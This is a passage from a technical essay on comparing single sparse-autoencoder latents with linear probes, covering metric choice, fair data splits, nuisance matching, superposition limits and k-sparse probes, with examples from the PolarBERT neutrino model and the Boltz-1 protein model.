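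The rule for selecting a latent also affects the score. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues pick latents by comparing their average activation on positive and negative examples. In PolarBERT's dictionary, this rule would have picked a poor classifier. Latent 973 had the largest difference in average activation between clean and auxiliary-dominated events, but it was active on 41% of events and had an AUROC of only 0.561. Its average activation also rose steeply with an event's total charge, yet it separated the top fifth of events by charge from the bottom fifth with an AUROC of 0.532, barely better than chance. A latent's average activation can show a clear trend even when its activation varies so much between individual inputs that it is useless for classifying them.

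Very rare latents may be impossible to test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe this problem for a test in which a language model predicts from a description when a latent will be active. Their hypothetical latent is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens, and a random validation sample may contain neither. AUROC has the same problem. In a random sample of 10,000 tokens, such a latent has a 37% chance of never being active. Every pair is then a tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever it encodes.

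### Rules for a fair comparison

The probe and the latent should use the same data splits for fitting, selection and scoring. Fitting a probe is a search over weights, just as selecting a latent is a search over the dictionary, so both scores are inflated on the data used for the search. Scoring only the probe on new data therefore favours the latent, and the reverse favours the probe. Researchers can measure what each search achieves on its own by selecting latents from a dictionary of random directions and by training the probe on control tasks with arbitrary labels.

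We then fit a small model on the training data with the chosen latent as its only input. For a quantity, this is a linear regression with one slope and one offset. For a yes/no concept, it is a logistic regression, which also learns the sign of the relationship, since a latent active mainly on negative examples can predict the concept as well as one active mainly on positive examples.

Researchers should tune the probe's regularisation strength using only the training data, usually by cross-validation, because too little regularisation makes the probe overfit and too much makes it underfit. If they try several strengths and report the best held-out score, they are again using the test data to choose the probe.

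In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much such details matter for tests with a few latents. He ran each SAEBench test five times, with different random seeds, on a single SAE with about 65,000 latents. With one latent, the original probing test had an average accuracy of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.009, so a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. A newer version, which covers 113 data sets instead of five and tunes the regularisation by cross-validation, needed a difference of only 0.004. Chanin attributes its reliability to these two changes, but the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

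Such noise can easily hide small differences between dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random seeds. On the original test with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. The objection to AUROC also applies to accuracy here, because for an on/off latent and balanced classes, predicting "positive" whenever the latent is active also has an accuracy of 0.5 + (r − f)/2.

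A fair comparison also needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. The simplest method is to resample the held-out examples with replacement many times and compute the difference between the probe's and the latent's scores on each resample. Both are scored on the same examples, so much of the noise cancels. R² needs particular care because its denominator is also an estimate. Hawinkel and colleagues show that the model's and the baseline's errors are usually positively correlated, since both are computed from the same target values, and their standard error accounts for this correlation. They also stress that held-out R² depends on the number of training examples, so it describes a fitted model and not the activations alone.

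An interval based only on test examples leaves out the variation between dictionaries. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. The best latents for clean events had held-out AUROCs of 0.911, 0.874, 0.912 and 0.996. Training only the fourth would have made the concept look almost perfectly localised.

### Matching on nuisance variables

A latent can predict a concept by responding to something else that usually accompanies the concept. In the neutrino data, events dominated by auxiliary pulses are also dimmer, so a latent that responded only to brightness would separate them from clean events. A probe can use the same shortcut and combine it with many others.

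To remove known shortcuts, researchers pair positive and negative examples that agree on the nuisance variables, then recompute AUROC on the matched sample. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched events on pulse count, total charge, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. Under the strictest matching, the AUROC of latent 640 fell from 0.911 to 0.787, so part of its success had come from these variables. A test on clean events alone showed this more directly, as the latent separated bright events from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.821. They therefore describe it as a latent for bright, clean events.

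Matching can also raise a score, as it did for a second latent for clean events, whose AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.837. The matched sample contains a different mix of events, so the change in AUROC is not simply a measure of how much the latent relied on shortcuts.

Matching is sometimes impossible. For the auxiliary latent, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no usable pairs of events matched on the number of non-auxiliary pulses, because that number almost determines whether an event belongs to the clean or the auxiliary-dominated group. Any such pairs would have consisted of unusual events. Matching on a variable that is almost part of the concept's definition removes the concept along with the shortcut. Matching also does not control for shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

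Comparing a probe with latents requires testing both on the same matched sample. The probe for PolarBERT's errors was tested only on ordinary held-out data, whereas a latent also had to pass the matched test. The probe succeeded and every latent failed partly because the requirement for latents was stricter. The gap might remain if both were tested on the matched sample, but the published scores do not show how large it would be.

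### Reading the gap between two scores

Near the top of AUROC's range, small differences in its value correspond to large differences in how well the scores separate the two classes. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve, with equal widths and as many positives as negatives. The table gives the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, and the errors for a cut-off halfway between the centres.

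| Distance | AUROC | Examples misclassified | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 31% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 16% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 7% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2% | 0.80 |

Increasing the distance from 3 to 4 raises AUROC by only 0.015 but removes two thirds of the errors. The difference is even greater for rare concepts. If one input in a thousand is positive and the cut-off is set to catch half of the positives, 27% of the inputs above the cut-off are positive at a distance of 3, and 94% at a distance of 4. A probe with an AUROC of 0.998 and a latent with an AUROC of 0.983 can thus look equally good even though the probe makes far fewer errors. For scores this high, error rates or precision at a stated cut-off are more informative than AUROC.

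An R² gap cannot be compared with an AUROC gap. Chance performance is an R² of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, and the table shows that equal steps in one metric correspond to unequal steps in the other. Rescaling cannot fix this, because no single formula converts AUROC into R². An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to an R² of 0.12 in the bell-curve model, but to an R² of 0.25 for the latent that was active on 40% of French texts.

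Label errors also affect the two scales differently. If a tenth of the labels in each of two balanced classes are wrong, a detector that is always right is on for 90% of the labelled positives and 10% of the labelled negatives, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 and an R² of 0.64. The scores of a probe for a cleanly labelled concept and a latent for a badly labelled one are therefore not comparable, even on the same scale.

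The PolarBERT results for the shape of the light pattern mix the two scales. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested latents on a yes/no contrast between elongated and compact events, but compared the results with probe R² values for continuous measures of shape. In their appendix, they report R² for both methods on several related measures. The raw probe scored 0.78 for how long the light lasted, and the best single latent scored 0.36. For how concentrated the charge was, the scores were 0.60 and 0.05.

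## Why a probe over all coordinates usually matches or beats the best latent

A probe over all coordinates should beat the best single latent in most comparisons, however the network encodes the concept, and part of its advantage follows from algebra alone. For the concentration of charge in PolarBERT, the raw probe reaches an R² of 0.60 and the best latent only 0.05, but this gap is weaker evidence of a distributed code than it looks.

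### The containment argument

Before the selection rule applies, a latent's score is w_j·x plus a constant, where w_j holds the latent's encoder weights. A linear probe can compute any function of the form w·x + b, including the latent's score with any slope and offset. With unlimited data, least squares finds the function of this form with the smallest mean squared error, so the probe's R² is at least as high as that of any latent's score.

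However, researchers test latents after applying the selection rule, which sets most of them to zero. A similar argument covers this case if the probe runs on all the latents. Such a probe outputs v·z + b, and setting all but one of its weights to zero reduces it to a probe on a single latent. With enough data, the full probe's squared error therefore cannot exceed that of the best single latent, whatever the selection rule. This is true however the network encodes the concept, so only the size of the gap between the two errors can be informative about the encoding.

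Neither version shows that a raw probe beats a latent after selection, or that a full-latent probe matches a raw one. Applying a linear probe with weights w to the SAE's reconstruction gives w·c + z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + …, which is linear in the latents. A full-latent probe can therefore do anything that such a probe can, and it could match every raw probe if the reconstruction were perfect.

A dictionary with a small reconstruction error could still lose a concept. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues normalised each of PolarBERT's 256 coordinates to a variance of 1, and their dictionary reconstructs 99.4% of the total variance. The missing 0.6% is about 1.5 times the variance of one coordinate, so a concept confined to one direction could in principle disappear. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that probes on SAE reconstructions did significantly worse on out-of-distribution data than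 probes on the original activations, which suggests that their SAEs discarded relevant information. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) likewise found that probes on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression baselines.

### What the threshold changes

A thresholded latent can beat every linear probe on the raw activations. Suppose the activation vector has a single coordinate x, and the concept is "an unusual temperature". Half the positive examples are hot and half are cold.

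| Input | x | Latent max(0, x) | Latent max(0, −x − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot (positive) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cold (positive) | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary (negative) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear score that rises with x ranks hot above ordinary and cold below it, and a falling score does the reverse. Either way, half of the pairs are ranked correctly, so every linear probe on x has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. The latent max(0, x) ranks hot above ordinary and ties cold with ordinary, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. With balanced classes, its R² is 0.33, compared with 0.02 for the best linear probe on x. The sum of the two latents is 2 for every positive and 0 for every negative, so a probe over all the latents separates the classes perfectly.

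This reversal requires an unusual arrangement. A fixed threshold changes only those pairs in which both examples fall below it, by turning them into ties. If such pairs make up a share q of the total, and the original score has an AUROC of A on them, the threshold changes the overall AUROC by

q(½ − A).

The threshold helps only if the score ranks those pairs worse than chance. In the temperature example, q is ½ and A is 0, so the gain is 0.25. For most concepts that a linear score can detect, positives probably tend to score higher than negatives below the threshold too, so the threshold lowers the AUROC.

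The threshold can lower a latent's AUROC substantially. Suppose the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with equal variance and means two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A latent that computes this score but has its threshold at the mean of the positives is zero on half of them, and its AUROC is only about 0.74. The latent trails the probe by 0.18 even though the concept lies on one direction and the dictionary has found that direction, so such a gap is not evidence of distributed encoding. Researchers can check for this cause by computing the latent's AUROC from its score before the threshold.

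With a top-k rule, a latent's activation also depends on the scores of the other latents. Even a high score is set to zero when k other latents score higher on the same input, so the input on which a latent scores higher can end up with the lower activation. A fixed threshold never reverses the order of two inputs in this way.

### Few labels, a different loss and shifted data

The containment argument assumes unlimited data, and with a finite sample overfitting lowers the probe's score. If the best possible probe for a concept has an R² of 0.5 and the best latent has 0.4, then by the formula in *Designing for Prediction*, an unregularised probe on 256 coordinates needs about 1,540 training examples to outperform the latent on average. A probe on 4,096 coordinates needs about 24,600. Regularisation lowers these numbers, but with a few dozen labels a good latent may still score higher, if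 those labels are enough to find it. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a similar hope that, where a probe on the full activations is hard to learn, the benefit of using sparse latents would outweigh the information they lose.

The argument also concerns squared error, while many comparisons report AUROC. Some linear function always matches or beats the AUROC of any latent's score before the threshold, but least squares or logistic regression may not produce it. For example, suppose nine of ten positives have x = 1, the tenth has x = −20, and all ten negatives have x = 0. The coordinate has an AUROC of 0.9. But the outlier pulls the positives' average down to −1.1, below that of the negatives, so both methods learn a negative weight and the resulting probe has an AUROC of 0.1. Outliers this extreme are harder to spot among thousands of coordinates than in one.

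Finally, the test data may differ from the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* studies this by training on some combinations of concepts and testing on another. Suppose three concepts have the directions f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart in a plane. Every text contains two of the concepts at strength 1, but the training data includes only two of the three possible pairs.

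| Concepts present | Activation vector | Reading along f₁ | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | no |

When the two training points have equal numbers of examples, a regularised probe for concept 1 places its boundary halfway between them. The three points form an equilateral triangle, so the third point, the new combination, lies on that boundary and the probe cannot classify it. A latent that projects onto f₁ and sets negative values to zero classifies all three correctly.

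A linear probe with the right weights would also have worked here, but the training data did not determine those weights. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* makes the stronger claim that, under superposition, the boundary between inputs with and without a concept can be curved in activation space, so a linear probe that is perfect on the training combinations can fail on new ones. It also finds that SAEs fail on new combinations, so latents do not generally have an advantage on shifted data either.

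### Labels and the cancelling of interference

When the probe does win, the two main reasons besides the threshold are that it learns from labels and that it can combine all 256 coordinates. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues give both reasons for expecting a probe to beat a single latent.

Labels let the probe find the best direction for the concept. Suppose activations vary equally and independently in all directions, and the concept's value is exactly the activation's component along one of them. The component along another direction, at an angle θ to the first, then predicts the concept with an R² of cos²θ, which is 0.75 at 30 degrees and 0.25 at 60. The probe can reduce the angle to zero. A dictionary latent gets close only if a similar direction also helps to reconstruct the activations sparsely. Chance alone helps very little in a space of many dimensions. The best of 1,024 random directions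 in 256 dimensions would have an R² of only about 0.05.

The size of PolarBERT's dictionary makes this a useful comparison for the concentration of charge. The probe's R² was 0.60, so the best random direction would reach about 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, not far below the best latent's 0.05. This estimate is rough because real activations vary more in some directions than others and the latents have thresholds. Still, it suggests that the dictionary contains almost nothing aligned with this concept, which reflects how the dictionary was trained as much as how the network encodes the concept.

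The ability to combine coordinates matters even when only one of them carries the concept. Let c be the strength of a concept and n an unrelated quantity, independent of c, each with a variance of 1. The layer has two coordinates:

x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n

The variance of x₁ is 2, and c contributes half of it, so x₁ alone predicts c with an R² of 0.5. The second coordinate, x₂, is independent of c and has an R² of 0. A probe over both coordinates finds the weights (1, −1) and reaches an R² of 1, because x₁ − x₂ = c. It uses x₂ only to remove the interference in x₁.

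The gap between the probe and the best coordinate depends on how strong the interference is. If n has a variance of 9, the R² of x₁ falls to 0.1, while the two coordinates together still reach 1. Partial cancellation also helps. If x₂ is n plus independent noise of variance 1, and n again has a variance of 1, the probe can halve the variance of the interference and reach an R² of 0.67.

Predicting c well requires both x₁ and x₂, so c is distributed over them in the sense used so far. But only x₁ changes when c changes. If "the network encodes the concept in distributed form" means that several coordinates carry the concept, then that claim is false here, even though the probe predicts c perfectly and the best single coordinate is a mediocre predictor.

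The gap would disappear if c were one of the coordinates. The activation vector in the example is c × (1, 0) + n × (1, 1), so a dictionary with these two directions could reconstruct it exactly. The encoder would have to read c with the weights (1, −1), although the decoder direction for c is (1, 0). Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) call the direction that a concept adds to the activations its representation vector, and the direction that reads it out its probe vector, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The probe vector for c has to be at right angles to the representation vector of n, which holds here because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0, but it need not match the representation vector of c.

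In this example the two vectors for c are 45 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors for a concept can be almost at right angles with every concept still readable, but only if the vectors are long. When all the vectors have length close to 1, the two for each concept must point in nearly the same direction. A low cosine between a probe's weights and a latent's decoder direction is therefore weak evidence that the probe and the latent concern different concepts. The probe's weights correspond more closely to the latent's encoder weights.

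### Why large weights do not locate a concept

Researchers sometimes inspect a probe's weights to locate a concept, and take many large weights as a sign of a distributed code. Brain-imaging researchers used classifier weights in the same way. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show why this fails in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their example, one sensor records a brain signal mixed with a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives the two sensors weights of equal size, so someone reading the weights would wrongly place the brain signal at both. The two nonzero weights show only that at least one of the sensors records the brain signal.

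An irrelevant coordinate can even have a larger weight than a relevant one. In their second example, the first channel averages 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, and the second averages 0 for both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has almost none. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92.

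Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which estimates how strongly each coordinate carries what the probe reads. For a single probe with output s, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, s)/Var(s).

In the example with c and n, the probe's output is c. Its covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the pattern is correctly (1, 0). Weights and pattern are proportional if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of neurons or latents.

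The simulations mixed a signal, a stronger distractor and random noise on a grid of 64 channels, and fitted logistic regressions to 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each. Without regularisation, the weights correlated at only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. A penalty on squared weights raised the correlation to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to zero raised it to 0.65. Patterns converted from the weights correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. All three kinds of probe put large weights in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal, and these weights were so stable across data sets that they would have passed a significance test.

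In the same simulations, the signal was equally strong in two corners of the grid, but the distractor overlapped with one of them. Channels in both corners had high covariance with the class label, but their correlation with it was high in the corner without the distractor and far lower in the other. AUROC and R² behave like correlation because they also depend on how far the concept stands out from everything else in a coordinate. A low score for a single coordinate can therefore mean that it barely carries the concept, or that it carries the concept along with a lot of interference.

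The problem is more serious in some data sets than in others. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in a patient's brain, varying the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that contained it. Electrodes without the added signal rarely ranked among the ten most heavily weighted, and false positives appeared only when the signal was weak relative to the noise. They conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted, but that it is hard to know for which data sets. In a layer with heavy superposition, many concepts share each neuron, so any one concept is probably a weak signal, and caution about the weights seems justified.

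An activation pattern is no more accurate than its probe, because any interference left in the probe's output also appears in the pattern. If two concepts usually occur together, the pattern for one also includes coordinates that carry only the other.

### How many concepts linear functions can read at once

Cancellation has a limit when a network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions. A probe vector in d dimensions can be at right angles to at most d − 1 independent directions, so with a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions it cannot avoid all of the others. Garg and colleagues therefore separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the familiar sum of concept directions, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of concept i. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector bᵢ whose reading bᵢ·x stays close to zᵢ. Since

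bᵢ·x = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + …,

every other concept j that is present disturbs the reading by zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

Suppose at most k of m concepts are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and every reading must be accurate to within ε. It is enough that no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, because the errors from k concepts then add up to at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d must grow with k²/ε². Keeping all pairs of the m directions below the limit adds a factor of log m, so for a fixed ε, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough.

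Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of representation and probe vectors can do much better. The table of all overlaps bᵢ·aⱼ has m rows, at most d of which are independent. A table with entries near 1 on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere needs many independent rows, so if d is too small, some concept must receive sizeable interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these interference terms have the same sign, and an input that contains exactly those k concepts produces a false reading. To avoid this, d must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

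A nonlinear method can do with far fewer. It searches for the combination of concepts with the smallest total strength that exactly explains the activation vector, and needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. The estimate from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* for a million concepts with 100 present follows from these two formulas if their unknown constants are set to 1:

nonlinear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920

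linear: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000

Both figures are therefore order-of-magnitude estimates of what is required. The theorem for strengths does not strictly cover this case, because it requires ε to exceed √5 × k^1.5/√m, which is 2.2 here, larger than any strength. The corresponding theorem for concepts that are simply present or absent does apply as stated, because it requires only that k be smaller than √m.

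The limit also applies to latents with a threshold. Garg and colleagues show that if an increasing function of w·x + b detects a concept without error, some cut-off on w·x does so too. In the temperature example, the latent beat every linear score, but this does not contradict the result because the latent still missed half of the positives. The proof assumes that each latent depends only on its own score, so it does not directly cover top-k rules.

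The bound is also a worst-case guarantee, which requires all concepts to remain readable for every possible combination. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) instead considers a fixed combination, with random directions and a small acceptable probability of failure. In that case, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough, so the number grows linearly with k rather than quadratically.

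A rough calculation suggests that a probe for one concept can be almost perfect in a typical layer despite the bound. If a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents a million concepts as random directions, and 100 of them are present at strength 1, the interference in each reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. An absent concept then reads 0 ± 0.16 and a present one 1 ± 0.16, so the AUROC for any chosen concept is almost 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, linear readings of all million concepts would miss about 3 of the 100 present and wrongly report about 4 others.

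This calculation assumes that all concepts are equally strong and that their directions don't depend on which concepts occur together. Interference would hide weaker concepts. Real networks may also give related concepts similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap makes each easier to detect when both are present. A probe trained on ordinary text can score well by exploiting that overlap, but it loses this advantage on "Christmas in July", where "Christmas" appears without "December".

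## From one latent to all of them: k-sparse probes

When the best single latent predicts a concept poorly but a probe predicts it well, we still don't know how many latents it would take to match the probe. It might take two or two hundred, and if the dictionary has lost part of the concept, even all of them might not be enough. Researchers find out by fitting probes to small sets of latents and enlarging the set step by step.

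### The procedure

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, introduced k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k nonzero weights. They fitted them to the neurons of seven Pythia language models for more than 100 concepts, such as a word's part of speech or the programming language of a file. The same steps work for latents:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a discovery set and a test set.
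2. On the discovery set, rank the coordinates by how well they seem to predict the concept.
3. Keep the top k and drop the rest.
4. Fit a new probe to those k coordinates, still on the discovery set.
5. Score the new probe on the test set.
6. Repeat for larger k and plot the score against k.
7. Read off k90, the smallest k at which the score reaches 90% of the full-latent probe's score.

Step 4 refits the probe because weights fitted to all the coordinates may be wrong once most coordinates are removed.

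The ranking in step 2 is a shortcut, needed because a dictionary of 1,024 latents contains about 3 × 10¹⁹ sets of eight, far too many to try. The simplest rule ranks each coordinate by the difference between its average on positive examples and its average on negative ones. Another rule fits a probe to all coordinates with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and ranks the coordinates by the size of their weights. When the target is a quantity, least-angle regression (LARS) can rank the coordinates by the order in which it adds them to the probe. It starts with the coordinate most correlated with the target and raises its weight until a second coordinate is equally correlated with the remaining error. It then adjusts both weights together until a third coordinate is as correlated with the error as those two, and so on.

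Rules that score one coordinate at a time can miss half of a useful pair. In the earlier example with x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n, a ranking by individual correlation with the concept c puts x₂ last, although subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels n. LARS can find x₂ because once x₁ has some weight, the remaining error contains n, which correlates with x₂.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several rules by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of positives that the probe finds: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They also included a much slower search for the best possible set of k neurons, limited to 50 candidates and one minute. These scores are averages on test data, using the best layer for each concept and model.

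| Ranking rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.755 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.902 |

The choice of ranking rule affects k90 much more than it affects the score, because the curves are flat and k90 is read along the horizontal axis. The scores of the three non-random rules never differ by more than 0.016 in this table, yet the L1 rule needs only five neurons to reach the average score that the difference-in-averages rule reaches with eight. Random neurons also score surprisingly well, so a k-sparse score means little without that baseline.

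The shape of the curve can be informative too. For the phrase "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases, but whose sum separates this phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Chanin and colleagues interpret a sudden rise in accuracy from one latent to two as a sign that the dictionary has split a concept in two. For "starts with L", one latent responds to capitals and another to lower-case letters. The accuracy of Gurnee and colleagues' probes for false statements kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% on the best layer. They doubt that these probes detected falsehood, and suspect that they detected a pattern of confusion that follows any unexpected completion. A slow rise may therefore mean that the label is only loosely related to anything the network represents.

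### Dividing the gap in two

The full-latent probe lies between the raw probe and the best latent, and its score divides the gap between them:

raw probe − best latent = (raw probe − full-latent probe) + (full-latent probe − best latent).

The first difference on the right measures what the dictionary loses. If it accounts for most of the gap, the concept may have been missing from the sparse code, and the weak latents are little evidence of how the network encodes it. The second difference measures what the dictionary retains but spreads over more than one latent.

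With enough data, the second difference cannot be negative, by the containment argument. The first difference can be negative because thresholds sometimes help, as in the temperature example. It equals the information lost minus whatever the thresholds add, so it can be zero even when some information is lost.

Neither difference indicates how many latents share the concept. That is what k90 is for.

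### The shape of the light in a neutrino detector

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report all the scores needed for this division. They predicted several measures of the light pattern from PolarBERT's eighth and last layer. They ranked the 1,024 latents with LARS on the discovery events, refitted a ridge regression to the top k, and scored it on separate events. They had almost 70,000 events for fitting, so overfitting should lower R² by less than 0.01, even for the probe on all 1,024 latents.

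| Measure (layer 8) | Raw probe R² | Full-latent probe R² | Best latent R² | Lost by the dictionary | Spread over latents | k90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the light lasts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 32 |
| Linearity | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 256 |
| Charge concentration (top-5 share) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 256 |

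For the first three measures, the dictionary loses almost no information that a linear read-out can detect, and almost all of the gap arises because the information is spread across several latents. For charge concentration, about a sixth of the gap (0.09 out of 0.55) comes from the dictionary and would remain however many latents the probe could use.

Two of the four raw scores in the table, 0.67 and 0.78, are above the range of 0.46 to 0.65 that the study's main text gives for the shape of the light. The main text does not specify the measures behind its range, so the two sets of scores probably come from different targets or different fits. Comparing the best-latent scores with that range, instead of with the table's raw scores, would give the wrong gaps.

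The k90 values vary more than the gaps do. Linearity and duration have nearly equal gaps, 0.41 and 0.42, but k90 is 128 for linearity and 32 for duration. All the reported k90 values are powers of two, which suggests that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried only those sizes. A k90 of 256 would then mean that the true number is somewhere from 129 to 256.

A k90 of 256 also equals the number of dimensions in the activation vector. Any 256 linearly independent directions span the whole space, so even random ones would match the raw probe exactly if they had no thresholds. Suppose the dictionary consisted of 1,024 random directions without thresholds, activations varied equally in every direction, and the concept was a linear function of the activations. By a rough calculation, the 32 directions most correlated with the concept would recover about 48% of the raw probe's R², the top 128 would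 recover about 80%, and about 185 would be needed to recover 90%. A rule like LARS, which accounts for the overlap between directions, would need fewer.

By this comparison, the k90 values of 128 and 256 are no evidence that the dictionary contains directions suited to linearity, vertical spread or charge concentration. Duration does better than chance, since 32 latents recover 90% of the full-latent score. The comparison puts the latents at a slight disadvantage, because their thresholds discard information that the random directions would keep. But it shows that a concept's needing 256 latents may reflect the dictionary more than the network. Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline of this kind for their neurons, fitting probes to k random directions.

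The results also depend on the layer. With a dictionary trained on layer 3, k90 falls from 32 to 16 for duration and from 256 to 64 for both vertical spread and charge concentration, but stays at 128 for linearity. The encoding of an event's depth in the ice changes even more, from a single latent at layer 2 to an apparently distributed form at layer 8, the last layer. At layer 2, one latent separates events by depth with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.984 after matching on nuisance variables. The best latent at layer 3 reaches 0.925, and no latent at layer 8 exceeds 0.598.

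### A localised concept and one with no latent

Event quality is the most localised concept that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found in the last layer. Its best latent, 640, has an AUROC of 0.91 for clean events, or 0.79 after matching. As a check, they ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. The tenth direction has an AUROC of 0.85 for the same events, or 0.73 after matching, so the latent separates them better. For events dominated by auxiliary pulses, the same component and the best latent perform about equally well, at 0.85 and 0.84.

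The finding held when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues retrained the dictionary with half or twice as many latents, and with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active per event. Each time, they found a latent for clean events, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.99. The latent for auxiliary pulses was less reliable. Of three other dictionaries trained from different seeds, two had a closest counterpart that scored only about 0.75 and failed some of the matched tests, and the third had no counterpart.

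By contrast, a probe for the size of PolarBERT's own error reaches an AUROC of 0.925, but no latent has been validated for it. The probe separates the quarter of events with the largest errors from the quarter with the smallest. Obvious properties of the event do not explain its success, since a classifier given the number of pulses, the total charge, two measures of auxiliary activity and the neutrino's zenith angle reaches only 0.787. The published k-sparse fits cover the shape of the light but not the error, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from information the dictionary loses and how much from information spread across many latents. It is also unknown how many latents it would take to match the probe.

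A good single read-out does not mean that the network relies on it, either. Removing latent 640 barely changes the direction that PolarBERT predicts.

### Helices and strands in a protein model

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, made a similar comparison on a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Boltz-1 first processes the protein's sequence in a 48-layer trunk, then generates atom positions in a diffusion module, which starts from noise and refines it in steps. Both parts hold an activation vector for each residue, the unit of a protein chain. Jedryszek and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the two parts, each with 2,048 latents, of which 256 are active at a time.

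A protein chain can wind into a helix or stretch into a strand, and the standard program DSSP labels each residue accordingly from a known structure. At the end of the trunk, the raw probe has an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best single latent has 0.73 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents recovers about 97% of the raw probe's F1 in the trunk. If that share holds for both concepts, the dictionary loses about 0.03 for helices and 0.02 for strands, and the rest of the gap between the raw probe and the best latent, 0.09 for helices and 0.29 for strands, is due to information spread over several latents.

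In the diffusion module, the full-latent probe recovers only about 82% of the raw probe's F1. The raw probes do as well there as in the trunk, scoring 0.83 for helices and 0.82 for strands. If the 82% applies to both, the dictionary loses about 0.15 on each, more than the entire gap for helices in the trunk. Someone who compared only the raw probe with the best latent would wrongly attribute this loss to a distributed code.

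The identity of each residue, one of 20 kinds, is a more localised concept. In the trunk, the probe scores 0.996, the best latents average about 0.86, and the best single neurons reach only 0.36. The dictionary thus separates residue types that the neurons mix together. Averaged across concepts, however, the best latent beats the best neuron by only 0.03 in the trunk and does slightly worse than the best neuron in the diffusion module.

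Jedryszek and colleagues scored all these read-outs with a metric that favours sparse latents. They computed precision over residues but recall over whole segments, counting a helix as found if the prediction overlapped any part of it. Helices in their data are about 12 residues long. A latent active on one residue of every helix and nowhere else would have an F1 of 1, but only 0.15 if recall were counted by residues. Strands average only 3.6 residues, so a latent that did the same for strands would gain less, because its F1 with recall counted by residues would already be 0.43. This may partly explain why the best latent scores higher for helices than for strands.

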